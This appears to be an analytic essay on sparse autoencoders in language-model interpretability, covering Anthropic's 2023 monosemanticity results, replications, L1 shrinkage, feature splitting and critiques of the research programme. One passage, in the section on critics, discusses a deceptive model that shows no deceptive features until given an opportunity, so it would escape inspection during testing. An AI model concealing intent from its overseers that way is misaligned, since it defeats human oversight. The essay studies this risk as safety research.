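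Bricken and colleagues explain this with a one-neuron example. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The neuron is either on or off, so the model can make only two different predictions.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has a loss of 0 in that case. In the other three quarters of cases it must divide its probability among three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82.
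- If the neuron is on for A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off. The loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss under cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss used above and in training language models, even though the model stores nothing in superposition. With squared error, the two arrangements tie. The neuron for A alone has an error of (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3 in three quarters of cases and zero in the rest, and the neuron for A and B always has an error of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, so both average 1/2. Bricken and colleagues note that such ties can occur. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so the L1 penalty has a better chance of keeping their latents monosemantic.

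A real neuron has graded outputs and works alongside many others, so the example only illustrates a mechanism. The evidence comes from Chen's experiments, which the paper describes in only a few sentences. Anthropic did have another reason for pessimism. The toy networks of November 2022 had become monosemantic with no apparent loss of performance, but further work on more realistic tasks suggested that this was peculiar to the original task.

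The main alternative to sparse autoencoders now looked much worse. But Chen's networks also confirmed that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, which weakened one argument for large dictionaries.

### Why Anthropic chose a weak algorithm

Classical dictionary-learning algorithms are more powerful than sparse autoencoders, but Bricken and colleagues tried several and had trouble with overfitting. Sparse autoencoders can also train on billions of examples, which the team thought was necessary for studying a model trained on varied text.

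Anthropic also chose an autoencoder because a stronger algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model itself can't use. Recovering a sparse code exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and a language model certainly doesn't do it in one pass through an MLP. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model could probably extract whatever the autoencoder can.

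The argument is sensible, but it makes success harder to measure. Aidan Ewart, a co-author of the Pythia paper, discussed it in a comment on *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, an October 2023 post by another member of that team. He said Anthropic had found that dictionaries from FISTA, an iterative algorithm, worked less well than sparse autoencoders, even though they reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same sparsity. If so, a dictionary can be better on both terms of the loss and still be worse for interpretability.

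Anthropic's autoencoder, unlike the Pythia version, had separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder, which helps when features overlap. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With a shared matrix, an input that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, gives the second latent a value of 0.6 before the bias. If the second latent has its own encoder direction, (0, 1.25), the first feature adds 0 to its value and the second feature, at strength 1, adds 1. The decoder can still use (0.6, 0.8) to rebuild the input. Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder directions of similar latents did tilt away from each other in this way.

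The team also revived dead latents during training. At four points, they took every latent that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed it at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

### The Arabic-script latent

To show that a latent can be monosemantic, Bricken and colleagues needed contexts that a computer could recognise without human judgement. Arabic script suits this because its characters occupy known ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. For each token, they estimated how much more probable the text was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole, and compared this proxy with the activations of one latent.

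Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, so it is about 620 times as common there as in the data overall. Its share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when the activation is above 5.

The latent also does not activate on some Arabic text. In a random sample of text, it did not activate on five instances of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. When the model's vocabulary splits a letter into two tokens, the latent activates only on the second. The correlation between the latent and the proxy was 0.74 across 40 million tokens.

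Bricken and colleagues then set the latent's activation to zero, which made the Arabic tokens in a passage less probable. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model produced Arabic text instead. This is strong evidence that the latent corresponds to something in the model, because they trained the autoencoder only on the MLP's activations, with no information about how those activations affect the output.

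No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the latent does. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team checked the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one example in Arabic script across all neurons.

In the second transformer, the closest latent's activations correlated with the original's at 0.91, but the two latents' effects on the output correlated at only 0.23 across the vocabulary. Both latents clearly raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens look like random noise, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference from superposition.

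Anthropic studied three other latents in the same way. One responds to DNA sequences, one to Hebrew script, and one to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

| Latent | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with closest latent in second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

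Some of the correlations are low because the proxies are inaccurate. The base64 proxy also counts hexadecimal numbers, which have a latent of their own, and the DNA proxy misses sequences with spaces in them. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they cherry-picked the four cases because they were easy to analyse. For most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, nobody could write a simple proxy. The four cases show that an autoencoder can find monosemantic latents that no single neuron matches, but not how common such latents are.

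### How interpretable the typical latent was

Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without being told which were which. Each sample came from a narrow band of activation strengths. He formed a hypothesis about the latent or neuron as a whole and gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the activations fitted, 3 for how well the effects on the output fitted, and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that he could not form a hypothesis.

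The team sampled activations at every strength, whereas earlier work had relied on the strongest ones. The ratings still came from one person, Jermyn, who had helped write the scoring rules. He may also have been able to guess which samples came from neurons, since neurons are active on far more tokens. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of 12 points out of 14. The absolute score is less certain, because the bands were evenly spaced from zero to the maximum. Rare strong activations therefore counted as much as common weak ones, which Jermyn found fitted his hypotheses less well. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or hardly ever activated.

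Bricken and colleagues suggested that the fit was poor at low strengths because a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the feature it should represent. Its strongest activations would still come from that feature, but other features could activate it weakly. A detector built on the latent would then need a high threshold, and would miss faint instances of the feature.

For a larger sample, Anthropic used its own language model, Claude 2, in a version of the OpenAI scoring method. Claude wrote a description of each latent from 49 examples, then used the description to predict the latent's activations on about 60 new ones. Again the latents scored clearly higher than the neurons. Claude also judged, from the description alone, whether the latent makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Cunningham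 and colleagues' score had no equivalent of this test, which checks a description against evidence that Claude had not used to write it.

An appendix contains a less favourable result. The 60 examples contained far more text that activates the latent than ordinary text does. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted them to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed relatively little. They considered this a problem with the reweighting, because it penalises a description heavily for a few false alarms. For example, if a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and its description wrongly predicts an activation on one token in 1,000, there will be ten false alarms for every real activation. The objection is fair when the aim is to compare latents with neurons, but someone using a description to predict what a latent will do on ordinary text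 would face those false alarms.

### Structure in the model or in the data

The latents in the two transformers were generally similar, not just in the four chosen cases. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that the latents are more than an artefact of one training run. However, both transformers learned from the same text, so the agreement could come from patterns in the text that would appear in the activations of almost any network.

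They tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys everything the model has learned but keeps the distribution of its weights. Then they trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others, which the team could not make much sense of, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The human ratings were better for the trained model. Claude's guesses about how the shuffled model's latents affected the output were no better than chance, as expected with random weights.

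However, the shuffled model had the higher median on the main automated score. Bricken and colleagues traced this to single-token latents, which are more common in the shuffled model and trivial to describe. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as well as polysemantic neurons.

The explanation is convincing, and running this control was much better practice than anything in the earlier work on language models. But the explanation also means that a good average score on activations doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* made this problem much better known in 2025, but it was already visible in the October 2023 appendix. The causal tests and the output predictions don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

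### How much of the layer the latents explain

Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This increased the model's loss by 21% of the amount that setting the activations to zero did, which they describe as recovering 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary, with a weak L1 penalty, recovered 94.5%.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, partly because the baseline is a model with its MLP set to zero, which damages it unusually badly. In Neel Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), the autoencoder recovered 92% by this measure, but replacing every activation with its average recovered 25%, even though the average contains no information about the text. Measured from that 25%, the autoencoder recovered 67 of the remaining 75 points, or 89%. Bricken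 and colleagues also mention informal experiments in which a transformer with a much smaller MLP, trained from scratch, reached similarly high percentages.

Anthropic's researchers expected the last few per cent to be the hardest, because these probably depend on a very large number of rare features. The 79% figure measures how well the copy works, not how well anyone understands it, and some of the latents that contribute to it are polysemantic or have no known meaning.

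### Feature splitting

In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responds to base64. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three that do, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Two of the three latents are easy to explain: one fires mostly on letters and the other on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so the token after a single-digit token is unlikely to begin with a digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers using probes would probably have missed this pattern, as with the BERT factor for converted measurements.

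Other splits are harder to interpret. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. A simpler scheme would have one latent for "the" and another for physics, and both would activate on "the" in a physics text.

The L1 penalty discourages the simpler scheme. Suppose "the" and physics have perpendicular directions and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to produce the combined vector, while a single latent that points halfway between the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with spare latents can therefore reduce its loss by using one for the combination, even if the model represents the two features separately.

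Bricken and colleagues recognised that the penalty might be responsible for the combined latents, but thought that these latents were at least partly real. If the model represented "the" and physics independently, its prediction would be the sum of two general tendencies, one towards words that follow "the" and one towards words that occur in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. The latent for "the" in machine learning raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", while the general one for "the" in mathematical text favours words such as "denominator" and "remainder". These different effects on the output support their view but don't prove it, because the sum of two general tendencies could also favour "dataset" after "the" in a machine-learning text.

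Bricken and colleagues were optimistic that feature splitting meant researchers need not know the correct number of features. If features come in families with similar directions, a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of the model and a large one adds detail. But the earlier goal of listing every feature assumed that there was a definite list. They conceded that the correct number might not be well defined, for example if some features are continuous families with no natural division into parts. In January 2024 Anthropic's team wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series of interpretability papers, that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true" ones.

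### No reliable measure of success

Without a definite list of features, it was hard to know whether an autoencoder was any good. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work but found none satisfactory, and wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". They tried choosing the dictionary that gave the shortest combined description of the autoencoder and the data, but this often disagreed with their own judgement of which latents made sense. They ended up using several signs together, such as the reconstruction error, how often latents activated, and how the examples read to them, and they trusted human judgement most.

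Nanda pointed out a different problem with training on MLP activations. An MLP usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many directions in its activations have no effect on the rest of the model. In Anthropic's transformer, 512 neurons write to 128 dimensions, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions don't affect the MLP's output. The autoencoder still had to reconstruct them. Nanda suggested training on the MLP's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller.

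### The replications of October 2023

Nanda had trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a public one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons and a different activation function from Anthropic's model. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card. He concluded that the paper's core results held up. Excluding latents that were almost never active, six of the first eight he looked at seemed interpretable. That sample is very small, and the result is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 35% and 97%.

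Nanda also had to set aside far more latents than Anthropic did. About 60% of the latents in his dictionary were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and had no apparent meaning. If six in eight of the others were interpretable, about 30% of the whole dictionary would be. Almost all of the rare latents had the same encoder direction, and a second autoencoder with a different random start learned that direction too. He could not work out what it represented. When he prevented the autoencoder from using it, a new group of rare latents formed around another direction.

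A commenter suggested that these latents were on their way to becoming dead, and that they shared a direction because that direction activates least often. Nanda found this persuasive. He had used a simpler method than Anthropic's for reviving dead latents, which may explain why he had so many more of them. In February 2024 the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that most latents in Anthropic's very wide autoencoders also ended up in such a cluster, and called this a barrier to larger dictionaries.

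Nanda was most surprised by how many neurons the other latents involved. He had expected most of them to involve only a few, but about 92% were spread over many, 4% consisted mainly of two to ten, and 4% mainly of one. This agrees with the June replication on a small transformer. The result could mean that real features are spread over many neurons, which would explain why reading neurons one at a time works so badly. But Nanda could not rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and the autoencoder had added noise to them.

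In a post comparing the two teams' papers, the Pythia researcher treated them as a form of replication. The teams had used different code and studied different parts of very different models. Pythia-70M has about 19 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and the researcher estimated that Anthropic's model had about 200,000. Both teams found latents that people could describe and that affected the output as expected, which makes it unlikely that either result came from a bug or an odd choice of model. The teams were less independent in where they got the idea, since both had followed Sharkey and colleagues.

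The post also suggests why Anthropic succeeded with an MLP layer where the Pythia team had struggled. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, about 800 times the 10 million the post reports for the Pythia autoencoders, and revived dead latents during training. Another team could copy both of these choices. But Anthropic also used a much simpler model, and no one had yet tried the full training method on the MLP layers of a deeper one, so the reason for the success remained uncertain.

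### "Engineering rather than science"

In its forum announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic wrote that for the first time it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". In the paper's example, an autoencoder for a layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion weights, and training it might require more computation than training the language model itself. Bricken and colleagues still saw reason for optimism, because large AI companies are good at solving problems of that kind.

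In November, the popular blog Astral Codex Ten explained the result to a general audience in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Other researchers had begun to build on it by December, when *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* released autoencoders trained largely with Anthropic's method, along with the code. After the first layer, few of these autoencoders' latents responded only to one particular token, whereas many of Anthropic's had.

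Not everyone who tried to reproduce the paper became more optimistic. One researcher had at first blamed every uninterpretable latent on a bug or a poor choice of settings. *Limitations on the interpretability of learned features* describes how, after working on a replication, the researcher came to believe that even an autoencoder that found exactly the model's own features might produce some that people could not easily interpret.

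A later reviewer on the forum credited the paper with much of the field's turn towards sparse autoencoders, and called them the best current bet for finding which concepts a model represents, though "highly imperfect". That judgement dates from after 2023, so it is better evidence of the paper's influence than of how likely the bet was to succeed at the time.

The claim about engineering was premature on the evidence of October 2023. The paper gave good reasons to try the same recipe on a model with several layers, and Anthropic had the staff and computers to do so. Engineers can solve hard scaling problems when they can measure whether each change is an improvement, but Bricken and colleagues had no such measure. A model with shuffled weights had just scored higher than a trained one on the metric that was easiest to compute.

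## Warning signs and missing tests at the end of 2023

Bricken and colleagues had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Researchers trying to learn image representations without labels had the same problem five years earlier. By the end of 2023, several other objections to the programme were in print, some from theory, some from failed attempts to label neurons, and others from people who doubted that this kind of research would make AI safer.

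### What an unsupervised method has to assume

The image researchers were studying disentanglement. They wanted a representation in which each number stands for one factor behind a picture, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can learn this from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

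For example, suppose each data point is determined by two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent, have the same distribution, and determine the data just as well. No amount of unlabelled data could therefore distinguish the original factors from u and v, which each mix the two.

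Sparsity distinguishes z₁ and z₂ from u and v. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, a typical nonzero point is z = (1, 0), which has an L1 sum of 1. In terms of u and v, the same point is (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore selects the original factors. Conjecture's December 2022 report cited disentanglement research by Whittington and colleagues, in which autoencoders recovered known factors under constraints that included sparsity and non-negative activations.

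*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, explains that a method needs one assumption to arrive at a specific set of solutions and another to make those solutions match the process that generated the data. The L1 penalty supplies only the first. The second is the factual claim that the features language models use are sparse, and an autoencoder will return a sparse code whether or not that claim is true. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit.

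The experiments by Locatello and colleagues were a more direct warning than the theorem. The methods they tested produced the properties that their losses rewarded, but it seemed impossible to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentanglement also didn't seem to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for downstream tasks. Image models and language models differ enough that these results were only an analogy in 2023, but they were still a good reason to test early whether readable latents would make better classifiers.

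### Labels that fail on new text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Within one dataset, the sentences for a neuron had patterns that made the neuron look easy to interpret. Sentences from another dataset had patterns that did not match the first ones.

A neuron that behaves like this is easy to construct. Suppose its activation is the amount of sport in a text plus the amount of law. In a set of news stories, sport ranges from 0 to 5 and law from 0 to 1, so all the top examples are about sport. In a set of court rulings the ranges are reversed, and the top examples are about law. Each dataset therefore suggests a simple but wrong label. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered several geometric causes, including directions that match a concept only locally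 or only within one dataset. They recommended testing every hypothesis on more than one dataset.

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate sport from law in such cases. Bricken and colleagues also checked activations at every strength, which reveals some mixtures that don't show up in the top examples. But they examined their latents on the Pile, the same text they had used for training. Someone who wanted to detect harmful requests would use a latent on chat conversations, where it might respond to other things. In May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders still left out the literature on interpretability illusions, although its method seemed prone to them.

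The second warning of this kind appeared in September 2023. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes two tests of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first requires the neuron to activate on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others. The second requires that changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

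The first test is so strict that even Anthropic's latent for Arabic script would fail it. The second result is more damaging. The evidence for the latents was better on this point, because Anthropic had tested how they affect the model's output.

A supporter of sparse autoencoders could also take the study as an argument for the method. It ends by questioning whether neurons are the right level of analysis, and if they are the wrong units, they should be hard to explain. A sceptic could answer that the language models were bad at writing explanations, in which case their explanations of latents would fail too. Running both tests on a random sample of latents would have helped to decide between these views.

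### Shrinkage

A short calculation gives the size of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Suppose an activation vector contains a single feature at strength a, and one latent with the correct direction represents it with activation c. The loss is

(a − c)² + λc

where λ is the L1 coefficient. Its derivative with respect to c is −2(a − c) + λ, which is zero when

c = a − λ/2

If a = 2 and λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5. The loss is then 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect copy.

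The penalty reduces every feature's strength by the same λ/2, however strong the feature is. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 20 loses 2.5% of its strength and a feature of strength 1 loses half. For a feature weaker than 0.5, subtracting λ/2 gives a negative number, so the loss is lowest when the latent stays at zero. For example, with a feature of strength 0.4, staying at zero gives a loss of 0.16 and a perfect copy gives a loss of 0.4. The autoencoder therefore drops the feature, no matter how often it occurs.

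A supervised probe might still detect that feature. Suppose the probe's output averages 0.4 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would then misclassify only about 2% of cases in each group. This advantage for the probe is inferred from a case with one latent, not measured in an experiment. In a full autoencoder, other latents may pick up part of a weak feature, so we cannot use this calculation to estimate how much useful information a real autoencoder loses.

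Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey measured the effect in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* in early 2024. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the autoencoders' copies of the vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. They then gave each latent a scaling factor and trained these factors without the penalty. The scaling did not change when the latents activate, but it removed 16% of the increase in perplexity that the autoencoders had caused. Retraining the decoder as well removed 24%.

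Shrinkage therefore explains some of the damage that Cunningham and colleagues reported, but probably not most of it. The one-feature calculation is also too simple. It predicts that a feature's frequency has no effect on shrinkage, but Wright and Sharkey found a clear relationship between the two.

This problem was foreseeable without experiments on language models, because statisticians had long known it from the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression with the same penalty. In 2009, Belloni and Chernozhukov proposed fixing it by using the penalty to select the variables and then refitting the regression without the penalty. By April 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) had redesigned the autoencoder so that one part selects which latents are active and another sets how strongly.

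Shrinkage was repaired quickly, which suggests that it was a fault of one loss function and not a reason to reject the whole approach. It may still have been serious. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a later theoretical analysis by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that standard sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features, except under extreme conditions, because some features shrink and others vanish.

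### The model that draws giraffes

On 1 December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues published *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate about the field, on LessWrong. The comments below it, most of which were probably written that month, include a detailed dispute over whether latents correspond to anything the model uses.

Nanda had argued for superposition on the grounds that if a dictionary has 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half of them are interpretable, then there are eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied by describing an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers use only those numbers to draw. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably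 find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". Someone could then wrongly conclude that the model stores thousands of animals in superposition.

The later layers of this model do not use the concept of a giraffe. If a researcher set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the model would draw a unicorn even if its training data had contained none. A researcher needs the fifty numbers to understand how the model draws, but the autoencoder is unlikely to find them because furriness and size apply to every animal and so are never sparse. The L1 penalty favours a single latent for "giraffe" for the same reason that it favours one for "the" in physics texts.

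The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called this a great critique but argued that language models are different. The drawing model always does the same task, while a language model can do a huge number of tasks and does roughly one on any given input. A variable like height, which may matter in every drawing, is irrelevant to a Latin sentence or a piece of computer code, so it is sparse across all text. The dictionary also has a limited number of latents, so an autoencoder that could use 1,000 latents for individual animals might use only 50 more general ones, leaving the rest for other tasks.

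This reply is good for small dictionaries but weaker for larger ones, which have more room for individual animals. Anthropic had just found over a hundred latents for "the" in one of its larger dictionaries. Both sides could explain that result. A feasible way to distinguish between their views was to train a small model whose working variables are known and not sparse, then check whether an autoencoder finds them.

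Sam Marks, another commenter, reported an experiment on a related worry, that autoencoders find patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. He, Aaron Mueller and David Bau had trained autoencoders on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M after randomising its weights. Most latents activated on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded to a single token. When the team left the trained token embeddings in place, the best latents responded to a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Dictionaries trained on the normal model from different random starts had a similarity above 0.95 to each other. Their similarity to dictionaries trained on the randomised model was below 0.3, as far as Marks remembered.

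These results make it unlikely that the latents of a trained model come from the text alone. They don't address Bushnaq's objection, because his drawing model is also trained. Its activations contain the information that the animal is a giraffe, but the model may not use that information in this form. Success on toy data doesn't address the objection either, because a language model does more than compress features. A later post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, points out that the toy networks of 2022 had no other task, so it is natural that an autoencoder finds the same features.

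### Critics of the whole programme

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from early 2023, Casper asked interpretability researchers to show that their tools help with tasks engineers care about. He wanted benchmarks with known answers, such as networks with a deliberately planted flaw for the tools to find. Such a benchmark would have given the teams of 2023 the measure of success they lacked.

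A broader attack followed on 17 August, a month before the Pythia paper, when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He went through Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI and rejected most of them. As a general rule, he thought that anything one wants to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. He also thought that too many junior researchers were choosing the field.

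Much of the post is about finding deception. Segerie cited safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level transparency scale, on which only the top two levels would help against a deceptive model, and put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a model may not be thinking about deception until it has an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for a jungle. If so, someone could inspect every active feature during testing and see nothing suspicious. This is a serious problem for the hope of proving a model safe by listing its features, and better autoencoders wouldn't solve it.

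Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, disagreed strongly. He argued that people can rarely foresee the uses of basic science, and compared demanding them to asking for the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described his team's work as a bet that it would give other safety methods new capabilities. For example, each AI system in a debate might be able to check what topics the other is "thinking about".

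Ngo's argument supports some spending on any promising basic research, but it doesn't help decide how much. When discussing Segerie's numbers for junior researchers, Ngo himself agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, thought that detailed reverse engineering of models would be useful only if it met a very ambitious standard. He wanted an explanation of a randomly chosen part of a model to be good enough to build a replacement that worked as well as if the model had received 90% of its training. He put this at well above 99% of loss recovered. He estimated that explaining a trillion-parameter model this well would take at least 200,000 pages. He wrote that existing explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had picked the easiest cases.

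Anthropic's October results improved on this but still fell far short of his standard, since even the largest dictionary recovered only 94.5% of the loss in a one-layer model. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt called the dictionary-learning results a positive update but said he remained sceptical. Shah doubted that the field needed to reach 99% to have practical value, but he too was pessimistic about listing every feature.

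Over a year later, Segerie reviewed his own post and admitted that sparse autoencoders had surprised him. Friends of his had tried the idea, and it hadn't seemed to work. He still thought it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler baselines.

### Sharkey's own list of problems

Sharkey, who had led the Conjecture work and supervised the Pythia project, wrote a retrospective comment under his 2022 report. He listed four unsolved problems:

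- Autoencoders probably don't find the features that matter most for how the model works, and the ones they find are probably too fine-grained.
- They don't show how features interact, so there is a gap between a list of features and an account of the computation.
- They don't deal well with attention heads that do several unrelated things.
- The L1 penalty makes the activations too small, which he knew from private correspondence as well as from theory.

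The comment mentions Anthropic's paper, so Sharkey wrote it after early October 2023. He probably wrote it for LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022, whose results came out on 2 February 2024. The most likely date is December 2023 or January 2024, so a reader at the end of 2023 may not have seen the comment. Anthropic's work on feature splitting already pointed to the first problem, and Bushnaq gave a reason for it.

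Sharkey nevertheless expected sparse autoencoders to be "a pretty central method" in the field for the foreseeable future, and he was working on all four problems. Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that Sharkey's group later gave up on the method because of their views about the nature of concepts in transformers.

### The probe comparison

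By late 2023 there was a lot of evidence that simple linear methods could do useful things with a model's activations. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had shown how to find a direction for truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. In June 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used linear probes to choose a few attention heads in Alpaca, a public chat model, and pushed their activations in the "truthful" direction. The share of truthful answers on a standard test rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. LEACE, the concept-erasure method that Cunningham and colleagues had once used as a baseline, also dates from June. In October Marks and Max Tegmark reported that probes trained on one set of true and false statements also worked on others.

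Marks gave the best argument for looking beyond probes. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "humans believe this statement", and the two agree on every example people can label. A probe trained on those examples might learn either feature, and nobody could tell which until the two disagreed. With a list of latents, a researcher could find all the candidates for the truth feature and accept a statement only if all of them marked it as true. Alternatively, the researcher could trace what each candidate depends on and reject any that relied on latents for social reasoning.

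Greenblatt replied by asking "why not just train a probe?" He argued that a probe will do if a rough classifier is enough, and that otherwise choosing the right latent requires knowing precisely what each one means. He doubted that the dictionaries would provide this knowledge. He could imagine a search returning 30,000 latents that all looked a little like truth and none that clearly represented it. One could also train several probes and study what they depend on in the same way. He suggested building test cases in which the latents would be useful and other methods would not trivially succeed.

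Researchers could have run a first comparison between probes on activations and probes on sparse autoencoder latents in the autumn of 2023, using the labelled tasks from Gurnee and colleagues and the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M. Testing 100 tasks at each of the model's six layers would have required about 1,200 small classifiers, half trained on the 512 activations and half on the latents.

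The result would have been hard to interpret if the latents had lost. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M reconstructed the activations poorly, so a supporter could reasonably have blamed the loss on the dictionaries. Such a small model is also a poor place to look for truthfulness or harmful intent. A win for the latents would have been much more informative because of these handicaps. Even an unclear result would have given the teams a badly needed score to improve.

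The teams most likely left the test out because they weren't trying to build a classifier. They wanted to find things that no one had thought to label, and the natural baselines for that were neurons, PCA and ICA. Researchers also disagreed about priorities. Shah wanted more work on downstream tasks because, as he put it, they keep researchers honest, since someone who doesn't understand the model will fail at the task. He added that some of his colleagues thought such work would do less to solve basic problems like superposition. Both views are reasonable, but researchers who follow only the second may not learn for a long time whether their tools are useful.

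The lack of known features in real models is a weaker excuse for the missing tests, because labelled concepts can replace known features on a narrow task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) later did this by comparing autoencoders with dictionaries computed from such labels.

### What else a funder could have backed

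The closest alternative was more work on probes, steering and concept erasure. These methods already produced measurable results on models larger than Pythia-70M, but they usually find only what the researcher looks for, as Yun and colleagues had described in 2021. Training models without superposition had looked promising in late 2022, but by October 2023 Anthropic had given up on it. Researchers could also continue to trace circuits by hand through neurons and attention heads. Shah had become less excited about such projects because researchers kept applying the same well-tested techniques.

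Segerie thought the money would be better spent outside interpretability. His suggestions included adversarial attacks and training, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, technical work for AI governance, and systems that get the most out of the weakest model able to do a job. Most of these had a clearer route to practical use than sparse autoencoders did. None would have produced a list of what a model represents, so their appeal depended on how much a funder valued that list.

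### Four claims behind the bet

The case for a large commitment to sparse autoencoders depended on four claims: that language models use superposition, that autoencoders find the model's own features, that the method scales to large models, and that it outperforms simpler tools.

The method depended less on the first claim than on the others. Cunningham and colleagues had found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, so sparse directions might be useful even in a model without superposition. The third claim went furthest beyond its evidence. Cunningham and colleagues called the method "scalable" in their abstract, but the largest model they tested had 410 million parameters, and GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 400 times as large.

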